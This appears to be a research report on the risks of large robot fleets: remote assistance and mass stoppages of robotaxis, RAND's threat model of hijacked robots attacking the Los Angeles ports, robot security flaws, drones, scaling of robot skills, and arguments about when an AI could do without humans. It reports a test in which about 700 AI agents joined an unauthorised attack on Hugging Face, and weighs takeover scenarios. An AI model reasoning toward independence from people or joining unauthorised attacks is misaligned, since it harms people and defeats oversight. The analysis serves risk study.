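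If the link to the server drops, the robot gets no more reservations and stops. That is acceptable on a floor closed to people, where a stopped robot blocks only other robots. But the server is a weak point. When a fault hit Amazon's cloud division in October 2025, warehouse workers reported that systems were offline at many sites and that managers had sent some workers to wait in break rooms. It is unclear how many robots stopped.

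A robotaxi carries enough computing power to drive by itself, because at 50 km/h it travels 14 metres every second and cannot wait for a server. The operator's servers match cars with passengers, send out new software and pass the cars' requests for guidance to remote staff.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of self-driving vehicles what their remote staff do. Replying for the trucking company Aurora, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, states that its remote staff can only advise a truck and cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. Waymo's reply describes a similar system. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to an agent, who answers within seconds, and the car decides whether to follow the advice. In most cases the car resolves the question before the agent answers. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any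 time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely as a last resort, from a standstill and at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The speed limit makes sense because of the delay on the link. Waymo's agents in the Philippines have a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds. With that delay, a car at 50 km/h would move 3.5 metres before its video reached a remote driver, and about as far again before the driver's command arrived. The delay matters much less for advice such as "go around the parked van" than for steering.

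If the link fails, Waymo's cars are supposed to keep driving until they find a safe place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks are supposed to leave the motorway. But remote staff matter more than the companies suggest. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often these staff help. It also cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. An intruder at an agent's desk could presumably mislead cars in the same way, but not steer them.

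### Software updates

An intruder who replaced the driving software would have far more control. Makers normally protect updates with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A robot that properly checks signatures rejects software from anyone else. Careful operators also send each update to a few machines first and watch for problems.

A signature does not protect against the maker's mistakes, or against a maker that turns hostile. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, because computers that could not start could not download a fix. Robots could fail in the same way. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory for robot safety, warn that shutting down a fleet may require visits to many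 warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network link would make shutdown faster, but they point out that it is also a security risk.

### When many vehicles stop at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began to stall at junctions. The cars are programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late.

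A rough model shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and that each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. Seventy agents can answer

70 × 3,600 / 30 = 8,400 questions an hour

so the normal load of 3,000 keeps only 25 of them busy. Now suppose that the 800 cars in one region each ask a question every five minutes. Together with the other 2,200 cars, they send 11,800 questions an hour, and the queue grows by 3,400 an hour. After 15 minutes, a car would wait about six minutes for an answer. Waymo does not publish the real rates, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. A company can staff for the average as long as cars get into trouble independently, and a blackout gives hundreds of them the same trouble at the same moment.

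Waiting cars also cause new delays. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to free them in the right order. That is difficult if the software treats every car as a separate case.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, states that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but this is almost certainly the number of stoppages, not of cars. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800 cars, and Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, people had to fetch the car.

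In those few cases, Waymo cars still delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout, according to SFCTA. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have been unable to request help at all. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

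In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants operators to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo updated its whole fleet so that the cars call for help less often. A manager told the city in March 2026 that the company could now notify all cars of a regional blackout so that they don't need to call anyone. This removes the queue of calls, but a false message could also reach every car.

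An internal fault can have the same effect as a power cut. On 31 March 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some in the middle lanes of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that police blamed a "system malfunction". Analysts quoted by TechNode guessed that a fault in the cloud link or the software had triggered the cars' safe-stop function. Baidu had only hundreds of cars in the city, so the fault must have hit a large part of the fleet. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, says that China then stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles.

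The standard response to a fault in robotics is to stop, which is usually right for a single robot. But a hundred cars that stop on the same roads create a new hazard. The two incidents also show the least a hijacker could achieve, since an attacker who could only trigger the safe stop would still block streets.

### RAND's argument about hostile control

Vermeer and colleagues' RAND paper of September 2025 describes much worse outcomes. They imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, combined with robots that move well, have skilful hands and carry enough computing power to run it. If millions of such robots share a vulnerability, a single hack or update could turn them against their owners. Vermeer and colleagues sort the threats by who controls the robots and how much harm they do:

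| Who controls the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
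| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | – |

The paper also mentions a misaligned AGI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a possible attacker on the scale of a state, but gives no probabilities for any of these threats.

Their main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to some of the area's hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while driverless cars and locomotives block the roads and railway. The attack endangers a million people who live or work nearby, damages a large part of US refining capacity and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping. Recovery is slow because robots have replaced many of the people who knew how to make repairs.

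Most of the steps need little dexterity, but some need machines that hardly exist yet:

| Step | Does it need general dexterity? | Could machines in use today do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking roads | No | Yes, where robotaxis operate, for as long as it takes to remove them |
| Carrying explosives to the tanks | No | Drones and vehicles could carry a load |
| Obtaining and loading the explosives | Yes, unless people do it | No |
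| Blocking the railway | No | Hardly, since US freight trains have drivers |
| Leaving too few people to make repairs | Yes, because robots must first have taken over the repair work | No |

With today's machines, the attack would need human accomplices for its most dangerous part. Terrorists with drones are a serious threat even without a hijacked robot fleet. Hijacking would add the blocked roads and perhaps collisions.

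Collisions are harder for an attacker to cause than blockages. A robotaxi drives itself to its destination, so false instructions could be enough to send many cars to one place. But its software is also built to avoid hitting people, so to cause a collision an attacker would have to replace that software or feed it false data.

The worst scenarios require onboard AGI, which pushes them further into the future. The experiments with general AI models showed that the strongest are too large for a robot's computer, so an attacker would need a live link to a data centre to use one. The worst scenarios also require a robot with skilful hands, and no such robot is on sale. Vermeer and colleagues' "millions of robots" are mostly other machines. Their count combines warehouse robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, and their sources include a forecast for partially autonomous cars, which still have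 drivers.

### RAND's remedies and what they would cost

Vermeer and colleagues propose that engineers design robots to be safe first, then secure them against tampering and hacking, and that governments add laws where this is not enough. They suggest nine possible rules:

- ban AGI from the software that controls mobile robots
- ban AGI from writing or downloading such software without human approval
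- ban wireless reception except from authorised sources
- limit speed, range of motion and torque
- allow software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station
- require an encrypted link through which authorised people can take control
- require receivers that obey keep-away signals around sensitive sites
- require ways to shut a robot down safely by radio
- require beacons that announce a robot's position and status

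They also borrow a principle from computer security, that a machine should have only the functions its job requires. For robots that need broad abilities, they suggest bans at the most sensitive sites and an authority like those that oversee aviation.

The paper concedes that such limits would make robots less valuable, and that few restrictions, if any, would be free of regret. But it doesn't estimate how much value each limit would remove. Some would probably remove little. A warehouse robot already returns to a charger several times a day, so updating it by cable would delay a security fix only by hours. Torque limits would make a robot that lifts boxes much less useful but would barely affect one that dusts shelves. A ban on AGI in controllers could prohibit the feature that humanoid makers hope to sell, and regulators would first have to decide what counts as AGI.

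Several of the rules also conflict. Keep-away signals, remote shutdown and human override all add ways to command a robot from outside. A forged shutdown signal could cause another incident like the one in Wuhan, so these channels would need the same protection as updates. The cable rule, by contrast, would have stopped Waymo from correcting its cars' behaviour wirelessly, although the cars could have received the correction at their depots.

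### Published security flaws

Researchers have found serious flaws in robots already on sale. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported in March 2025 that Unitree's Go1 quadruped contained an undocumented remote-access service and that more than 1,900 robots had registered with it over time. Unitree shut the service down. In September 2025 the same researchers published a flaw in newer Unitree machines, including the Go2 quadruped and the G1 and H1 humanoids. It let an intruder within wireless range take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. Unitree had stopped answering the researchers two months earlier, but after publication it said it had completed most of the fixes. It did not say how many robots the flaw affected or how many owners had installed the fixes.

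In the same month, the Spanish security company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 sent data about its condition and sensors to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. This is a privacy problem, and it also shows that the robot regularly connects to outside servers.

A flaw in a company's servers can expose many more machines at once. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal was only trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum when he found that he could access about 7,000 DJI vacuums in 24 countries, including their cameras. DJI fixed the flaw within days. In 2025 a researcher known as BobDaHacker found that outsiders could redirect serving robots from Pudu, a Chinese maker that has shipped more than 100,000 machines. Pudu fixed the flaw after he wrote to some of its customers. Nobody has published how many robots were open to attack.

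The largest case involves ordinary cars. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a moving Jeep from miles away, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw. The case supports RAND's claim that over a million machines can share one vulnerability, but it does not show that an attacker could have controlled them all at once.

In all of these cases except the Jeep, the robots could do little harm. The researchers also looked for flaws in order to report them, but criminals have used some of these flaws. In May 2024, strangers took over several Ecovacs vacuums in US homes and shouted insults through the speakers. There is no public record of a hijacked humanoid injuring anyone.

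AI systems may make such break-ins easier. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test that July, though no robots were involved.

### Military drones and armed ground robots

RAND's paper leaves out robots that states build for war, which are the only armed robots that exist in large numbers. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, or more than 12,000 a day. Russia builds them on a similar scale. These drones far outnumber humanoids, but each usually flies only once.

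Most of these drones have a human pilot, who wears goggles that show the drone's camera view. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian attack drones failed to reach their targets. At those rates, it takes an average of two and a half to five drones for one to reach its target. Many fail because jamming cuts the radio link, and others because of weather, technical faults or pilot error.

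Both armies have found two ways around jamming. One is a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone and carries video and commands without radio. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, and the drone still needs a pilot. The other is software that guides the drone over the last few hundred metres to a target its pilot has chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise success rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her figures come largely from Ukrainian developers and users.

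Drones can also coordinate with each other. In 2025 the Ukrainian company Swarmer said its software had been used in more than 100 missions in which drones decided among themselves when to strike, typically in groups of three and sometimes as many as eight. People still picked the target area and authorised the attack. Such coordination reduces the number of operators needed, but it is far from one system directing thousands of aircraft.

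Ground robots are much rarer. Ukraine planned to field 15,000 in 2025, mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Some carry machine guns, which a soldier aims and fires remotely. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots, though dozens of people operated them from behind the lines. Another unit said in 2025 that one armed robot had held a position for about six weeks, with soldiers servicing it every couple of days. Mud, craters and lost radio signals stop ground robots more often than they stop aircraft.

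These drones would be difficult to hijack as a single fleet. Many are stored in boxes without a battery or explosives until a crew prepares them, and units use many types of drone with different radios. The drones also show that a fleet can be extremely dangerous without general dexterity, provided that thousands of people load, launch and replace its machines.

More autonomy would reduce the need for those people. Alt and colleagues argue that this could make a coup easier, because a leader would need the consent of fewer soldiers. Such a leader would already control the robots, so would not have to hack them. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or set how many people must agree.

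### What limits a hijacking

People who doubt RAND's scenario can point out that robots come from many makers, run for only a few hours and have off switches. These limits are real, but each is weaker for some machines than for others.

Different makers use different software, so one flaw seldom affects every robot. But two makers, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about three quarters of all humanoids in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count. Robots from rival makers can also share chips, open-source software or a cloud provider. Even so, an attacker would reach only some of a maker's robots. If a flaw affected 20,000 humanoids, half of them were switched on and half of those were online, the attacker could reach 5,000, or ten in each of 500 towns if they were spread evenly.

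Physical switches work well for a robot that a person can approach. Software cannot overrule an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors, though a walking humanoid will then fall over. Owners can also unplug a robot vacuum's charger or close a door to block the robot. Nobody can press a button on a drone in flight or an empty car in moving traffic, so the remote shutdown on RAND's list matters most for vehicles and aircraft.

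Batteries limit how long an attack can last more than how much harm it does. A small drone flies for only about half an hour, but a collision takes seconds. A vehicle can also still do harm after its battery runs out. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock that July until they ran out of power, then blocked traffic for hours.

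## How quickly abilities are improving

Weak hands and unreliable control policies keep today's robots from forming a general-purpose fleet, but that would not be very reassuring if both problems were about to be solved. Measuring the rate of progress requires testing successive robots on the same task under the same conditions. Researchers have many comparisons of this kind for language models but very few for robots.

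### The few like-for-like series

Improvement is best documented in running. The winning time in Beijing's robot half-marathon fell by more than two thirds in a year, and the race organisers did the timing.

The most useful series of results for work with the hands comes from Generalist AI, a US start-up whose founders used to work at Google DeepMind. In April 2026 it compared its new model, GEN-1, with the version of GEN-0 it had presented five months earlier. It also tested a version of GEN-0 that had learned each task without pretraining.

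| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0, and needed only about an hour of robot data for each task.

These are large gains for five months, but the advertised rise in average success from 64 to 99 per cent covers only the three tasks in the table, which the company chose itself. It concedes that GEN-1 does not reach 99 per cent on every task it has tried. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the tests. The Robot Report presents the figures as Generalist AI's claims. Elite Robots (2026) repeats them in a press release, but it worked with Generalist AI on the project.

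Generalist AI tested its next model, GEN-1.5, on different tasks, so the results do not extend the series. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Brief training on five minutes of data raised this to 83 per cent. If the results hold up, the time needed to teach a robot a simple task is falling very fast.

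Simulated benchmarks go back further. One of the most common is LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks for a virtual arm. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists older published scores beside its own. OpenVLA, from June 2024, scored 76.5 per cent, and π0, from October 2024, scored 94.2. The ScaleVLA policy scored 96.1 per cent in November 2026. Recent gains look small only because the test has become too easy. When the team changed the objects or the surroundings without retraining the policy, its success rate fell to 45.1 per cent. *X2Real* found a similar weakness in four other policies, which all scored lower outside their training conditions and often got partway through a task without finishing it.

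No public test seems to have tracked the manual skills of real robots over several years, but *RoboDojo* could become one. By July 2026 it had tested ten policies, giving each 180 attempts at 18 real tasks. Expert operators also did these tasks by remote control on the same kind of hardware, so later editions could show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the policy and how much from the robot's body.

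The work of resetting and grading each attempt has been a large obstacle to such series. *ScaleEvals* (2026), from Nvidia, describes a method in which robots go from task to task without resets, one AI model proposes the tasks, and another grades the attempts. The grader's verdicts matched people's 90.7 per cent of the time, and the method cut active human labour by 98 per cent over more than 3,000 attempts.

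### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts how a model's error falls as developers add data, computing power or adjustable numbers. Such laws gave the makers of language models confidence to pay for much larger training runs, because they could estimate the improvement in advance. In November 2025 Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claimed a similar law for robots:

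*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^α

Here *D* is the amount of pretraining data, *L* is the error on a task after fine-tuning, and *D*_c and α are constants fitted to that task. The larger α is, the faster the error falls as data grows. Halving the error takes four times as much data if α is 0.5, and 1,024 times as much if α is 0.1.

GEN-0 trained on more than 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation from homes, warehouses and workplaces. Most or all of the recordings were of people rather than robots. The company mentions "data collection devices and robots" in its GEN-0 post, but says in its GEN-1 post that neither base model used any robot data.

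Generalist AI measured the error by giving the model part of a recording and comparing the motion it predicted with the motion that followed. Models with more pretraining had lower errors on all 16 sets of tasks. A network with one billion adjustable numbers stopped improving early, while networks with six and seven billion kept improving. The company also ran blind comparisons on real robots, in which more pretraining led to more successes. The best models reached 99 per cent success on certain tasks, but they had also trained on more than 550 hours of data from those tasks.

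The blind trials matter more than the formula, because a low prediction error does not guarantee success. A robot can copy a person's movements almost perfectly and still miss a hole by two millimetres. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose not to use prediction error as their main measure in *The Curse of Precision* because it did not reliably track success.

Other teams have found similar trends in their own data, which supports the general idea but doesn't check Generalist AI's numbers. *EgoScale* (2026) used between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video, and each doubling of the data reduced the prediction error by about the same amount. On real robots, average task completion rose from 30 to 71 per cent over that range, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). *Motus2* (2026) found the same pattern with paired cameras, and *λ0* (2026)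 found it for a humanoid that walks while it handles objects.

A straight-line trend like this must eventually bend because an error cannot fall below zero. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tested how well such trends extrapolate, using models that predict what will happen after a robot moves. The team fitted several formulas to its smaller models and used them to predict the errors of two larger ones. A curved version of the power law was two to three times more accurate than the ordinary one.

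### Why precise work needs so much more data

Xu and colleagues tested how much more data robots need as tasks demand more precision. In simulation, they trained more than 100 policies on three tasks, including one in which an arm pushes a square peg into a square hole. For a fixed gap between peg and hole, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. Halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations with a 10 mm gap, and about 38 times as many with a 4 mm gap.

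They then fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations *N* that a policy needs to reach a given success rate:

log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

*P* is the gap, and *c* is the smallest gap the system could ever manage, which was 2.35 mm for the peg. Their fitted numbers for 90 per cent success (*m* = 28.62, *n* = 7.42) give the following, if the logarithm is to base 2, the reading under which their two formulas agree:

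| Gap | Demonstrations needed for 90% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 28 million |

The larger figures are extrapolated from training sets of at most a few thousand demonstrations, and they apply to a small network without pretraining. But the pattern is a serious problem for a fleet that has to do repairs, because repairs often involve parts that fit to within a fraction of a millimetre.

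A wrist camera or a better demonstrator lowered the limit *c*, so engineers can sometimes add a better sensor instead of collecting an impossibly large amount of data. Factories have long done precise work with hand-written control methods that need no demonstrations.

### One per cent of the computing power

Developers have used relatively little computing power to train robot models. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that had handled objects in the real world. As of 6 August 2025, the largest typically used about 1 per cent as much as the largest AI models in other fields. Training compute for robot models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018. At that pace, they would take roughly three years to reach the level that the largest models in other fields had reached in 2025.

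The estimate is rough. Epoch had to leave out many systems, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute well enough. Epoch also counts all the training of any model that affects the robot's movements, so the total for a robot policy built on a language model includes the compute used to train that language model. Robot-specific training had reached only about 10²³ operations, roughly 1/5,000 of what xAI used to train its language model Grok 4.

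Epoch's page still gave the 2025 figure in late November 2026, but by its own counting rule, the gap between manipulation models and the largest AI models has closed. GPT-6 Astra, one of the largest AI models in the world, qualifies as a manipulation model under that rule because it moved real robot arms in Robocurve's tests, though robot-specific training probably remains far smaller.

### Room to grow, or a shortage of data

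The 1 per cent figure could mean that robots have plenty of room to improve quickly. If developers found a good use for more compute, they could increase it a hundredfold with chips that already exist. The figure could also mean that extra compute would be wasted because there is too little data to train on. Epoch leans toward this second explanation, since many of the strongest robot models come from companies that could already afford much larger training runs. It adds that progress could speed up if the data shortage eased.

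Yu and colleagues have since tested the hopeful reading fairly directly. They kept the robot data and the part of the policy that produces motions the same, and changed only the pretrained model that interprets the images and instructions, using models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. On one set of LIBERO tasks, the largest model succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time with ten demonstrations per task, slightly more than a 2-billion-parameter model with fifty (85.6 per cent). On a real two-armed robot, the largest model plugged in a charger in nine of ten attempts, against four of ten for a small model. Most of the improvement came in lining up and inserting the plug, the kind of contact work that sceptics expect general knowledge to help with least.

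Ten attempts is a small sample, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide in about one of every 17 experiments. Larger models also didn't always do better. When the team altered the LIBERO scenes, a 32-billion-parameter model did worse than a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family. Several of the researchers work for the robot maker Galbot. The largest model ran on four data-centre graphics processors, so a robot that relied on it would need a network link. The robot still took a median of 114 seconds to plug in a charger.

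*Mind to Hand* (2025) found that its robot model's error followed a formula in which each further pass through the same recordings teaches the model less, so more compute cannot make up for a lack of new recordings indefinitely. Together, these results suggest that a larger pretrained model can replace a good share of the demonstrations for a new task, perhaps four in five, but that someone still has to record the rest.

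### Where more data could come from

Teleoperation gives the most direct data because it records which commands moved the robot, but every hour of recording requires one robot and one person. Generalist AI argues that delays, poor views and missing force feedback make operators slow and awkward, and that robots then learn to be slow. Still, Physical Intelligence's household results show that a company can do a lot with teleoperation.

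Wearable devices let people record training data without a robot. Generalist AI pays people to work with "data hands", wearable pincers that record small movements and video, as Ars Technica explains in *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. By April 2026 the company had collected half a million hours of recordings, as much as 250 people work in a year. The company's GEN-1 model is the best evidence for this method, though pincers cannot record what a person does with five fingers.

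Head cameras are cheaper still and leave the hands free, but software then has to estimate each finger's position from the picture. *EgoScale* needed two small extra datasets to match human hand movements to a robot's: about 50 hours from people wearing gloves and wrist trackers, and about 4 hours from the robot. The method also worked with a three-fingered Unitree hand. According to the survey, nobody knows how well it would work for hands even less like a person's.

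Simulation can supply practically unlimited practice, and it has worked very well for legged robots. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Differences between simulation and reality matter more for robot hands.

Video models, which generate or predict video of a scene, offer another kind of artificial practice. Epoch reports that Nvidia used its Cosmos models to produce training data for its robot policy GR00T N1. The evidence from *RoboJEPA* is about accurate prediction, but a robot that predicts well may still act badly.

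Robots at work could eventually produce more data than all of these. If the roughly 3,900 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 each recorded ten hours a day, they would match Generalist AI's half a million hours in under two weeks. But most of those hours would show the same few motions. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a policy gained far more from new settings and objects than from extra demonstrations in one place.

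Money may solve much of the quantity problem. If an hour of recording cost $20, the billion dollars Figure plans to spend would buy 50 million hours, 100 times what Generalist AI had in April. It's much less clear whether money can buy recordings of touch, or of the rare mistakes a robot has to recover from.

### How driving compares with other AI skills

Driving is the only physical skill in a broad comparison of AI progress by METR. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated that horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, was doubling about every 20 months. Over five years, doubling every 20 months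 lengthens a horizon eightfold, while doubling every four months lengthens it about 33,000-fold.

For FSD, METR used the average time *k* between moments when the driver had to take over. If such moments come at a constant rate, the chance of driving for a time *t* without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). This equals one half when

*t* = *k* · ln 2 ≈ 0.69 *k*

The data came from owners' surveys and tracking apps, so they may be biased toward roads where people trust the software. METR considers the choice of Tesla a bigger problem, because Waymo is probably far ahead but doesn't publish the necessary figures. Still, Tesla has improved slowly even though it can collect data from millions of cars, so a huge working fleet evidently doesn't guarantee fast progress.

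GEN-1's progress looks very different by the same kind of measure. Its improvement from 64 to 99 per cent success raised the average number of attempts per failure from about 3 to 100, or five doublings in five months. A company can get such a jump by concentrating on three repetitive tasks, whereas METR's driving figures cover whatever happened on the road. A general-purpose fleet would face conditions closer to those on the road. METR also collected scores for RLBench, a simulated robot-arm benchmark, but it still wants task-by-task data to find out whether longer tasks are harder for robots at all. In its later *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

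### Self-driving cars and pavement robots

Driverless cars show how long a convincing demonstration can take to become a service. In November 2007, six of them finished a DARPA race through mock city streets with other traffic. In 2009, Google began the project that is now Waymo, and in 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man alone through Austin, Texas. Waymo opened rides without a driver to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. It opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. METR notes that Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, long before it earned much money.

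Rare events caused much of the delay. Researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. One accident can also end a business. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a Waymo rival, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

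After the long delay, Waymo grew much faster than extrapolating from its slow years would have predicted. It went from about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling roughly every five months. Its fleet doubled from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to over 3,000 that December.

Starship's delivery robots had a much easier task. They are light, travel on pavements at walking pace, and are loaded by people. The company started in 2014 and began commercial deliveries in 2018. It had roughly 1,000 robots in 2021 and over 2,700 in October 2025, so the fleet grew less than threefold in about four years. A robot that works safely can still spread slowly because few customers need it.

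Humanoids may spread faster in warehouses than robotaxis did on roads, because a dropped box does much less harm than a road accident and a factory can try a humanoid without a city's permission. Homes are more like roads, because children and pets create many unusual situations. Robotaxis also started with a large advantage that robot hands lack, a cheap and durable body that people had been improving for a century.

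### Forecasts that have come due

Several old forecasts about robots can now be checked. The survey in the table, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, polled machine-learning researchers, and its dates are their median answers.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides (John Zimmer, Lyft) | 2016 | 2021 | Almost none did |
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis (Elon Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla started a small service in 2025, with staff in the cars |
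| A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker (survey) | 2016 | About 2022 | Still far too slow in February 2026 |
| A robot assembles any Lego set from its instructions (survey) | 2016 | About 2024 | Not by that date |
| A two-legged robot beats the fastest people over 5 km of city streets (survey) | 2016 | About 2028 | Probably early |
| A driverless taxi goes anywhere within part of a US city (Rodney Brooks) | 2018 | Not before 2032 | Waymo did this by 2024 |

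At its average pace in the 2026 half-marathon, Lightning would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, while the human record is 12 minutes and 35 seconds. A strict judge might not accept the result because Lightning ran in a separate, mapped lane.

Executives with something to sell predicted advances many years too early, and Musk repeated the mistake when he predicted thousands of working Optimus robots by the end of 2025. Brooks, who is also sceptical of humanoids, predicted driverless taxis about eight years too late. The researchers in the survey were not consistently early or late. They expected robots to fold laundry about six years before outrunning people, but robots learned to run first.

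## Arguments and forecasts about a fleet that needs no people

The forecasts old enough to check were about single abilities, such as folding laundry or driving a taxi. A self-sustaining fleet would need thousands of abilities at once. Nothing like it exists, so forecasts about it depend more on arguments than on measurements. When such a fleet might be built matters because an AI system that still needs people to run its power plants, mines and chip factories has a strong reason to keep them alive.

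### Why an AI system would still need people

In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI system could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that the AI system would probably doom itself too. Data centres depend on an electricity grid whose parts keep breaking, and people make and install the replacements. Graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, last about five to seven years. Only a few companies can do each step of making new ones, and their engineers learn much of the work on the job and never write it down. An AI system that killed these people would first lose its power supply, and later its chips would wear out with nobody to replace them.

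AI Impacts grants that the AI system might learn all this work by itself, but it could not be sure of its skills without practising them. People would notice an AI system running its own chip factory far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Skilful robot hands would not be enough either, because most people have excellent hands and still find a trade hard to learn. A commenter objected that the post does not try to solve these problems from the AI system's side, so it misses obvious partial solutions and overstates the difficulty.

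Two forum posts develop the argument. *One does not simply replace the humans* stresses that AI would need a long time to take control of every step from silicon mining to final assembly, and that other AI systems might appear in the meantime and defend people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI system without robots could still kill everyone and then stop running itself, or keep people alive and rule over them. It would need independent robots only to keep running without people. The post calls chip factories the main difficulty and guesses that robots could build the necessary industry in about a year, but it gives no calculation.

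Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, turned this dependence into a milestone that people can forecast. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. According to the full post on Planned Obsolescence, the AI systems would first have to keep the power on, which would take constant repairs. They could then run some more copies by making their software more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would need more mines, chips, buildings and power stations. To keep growing for centuries, they would also have to find new raw materials, cope with their own pollution and survive events such as geomagnetic storms.

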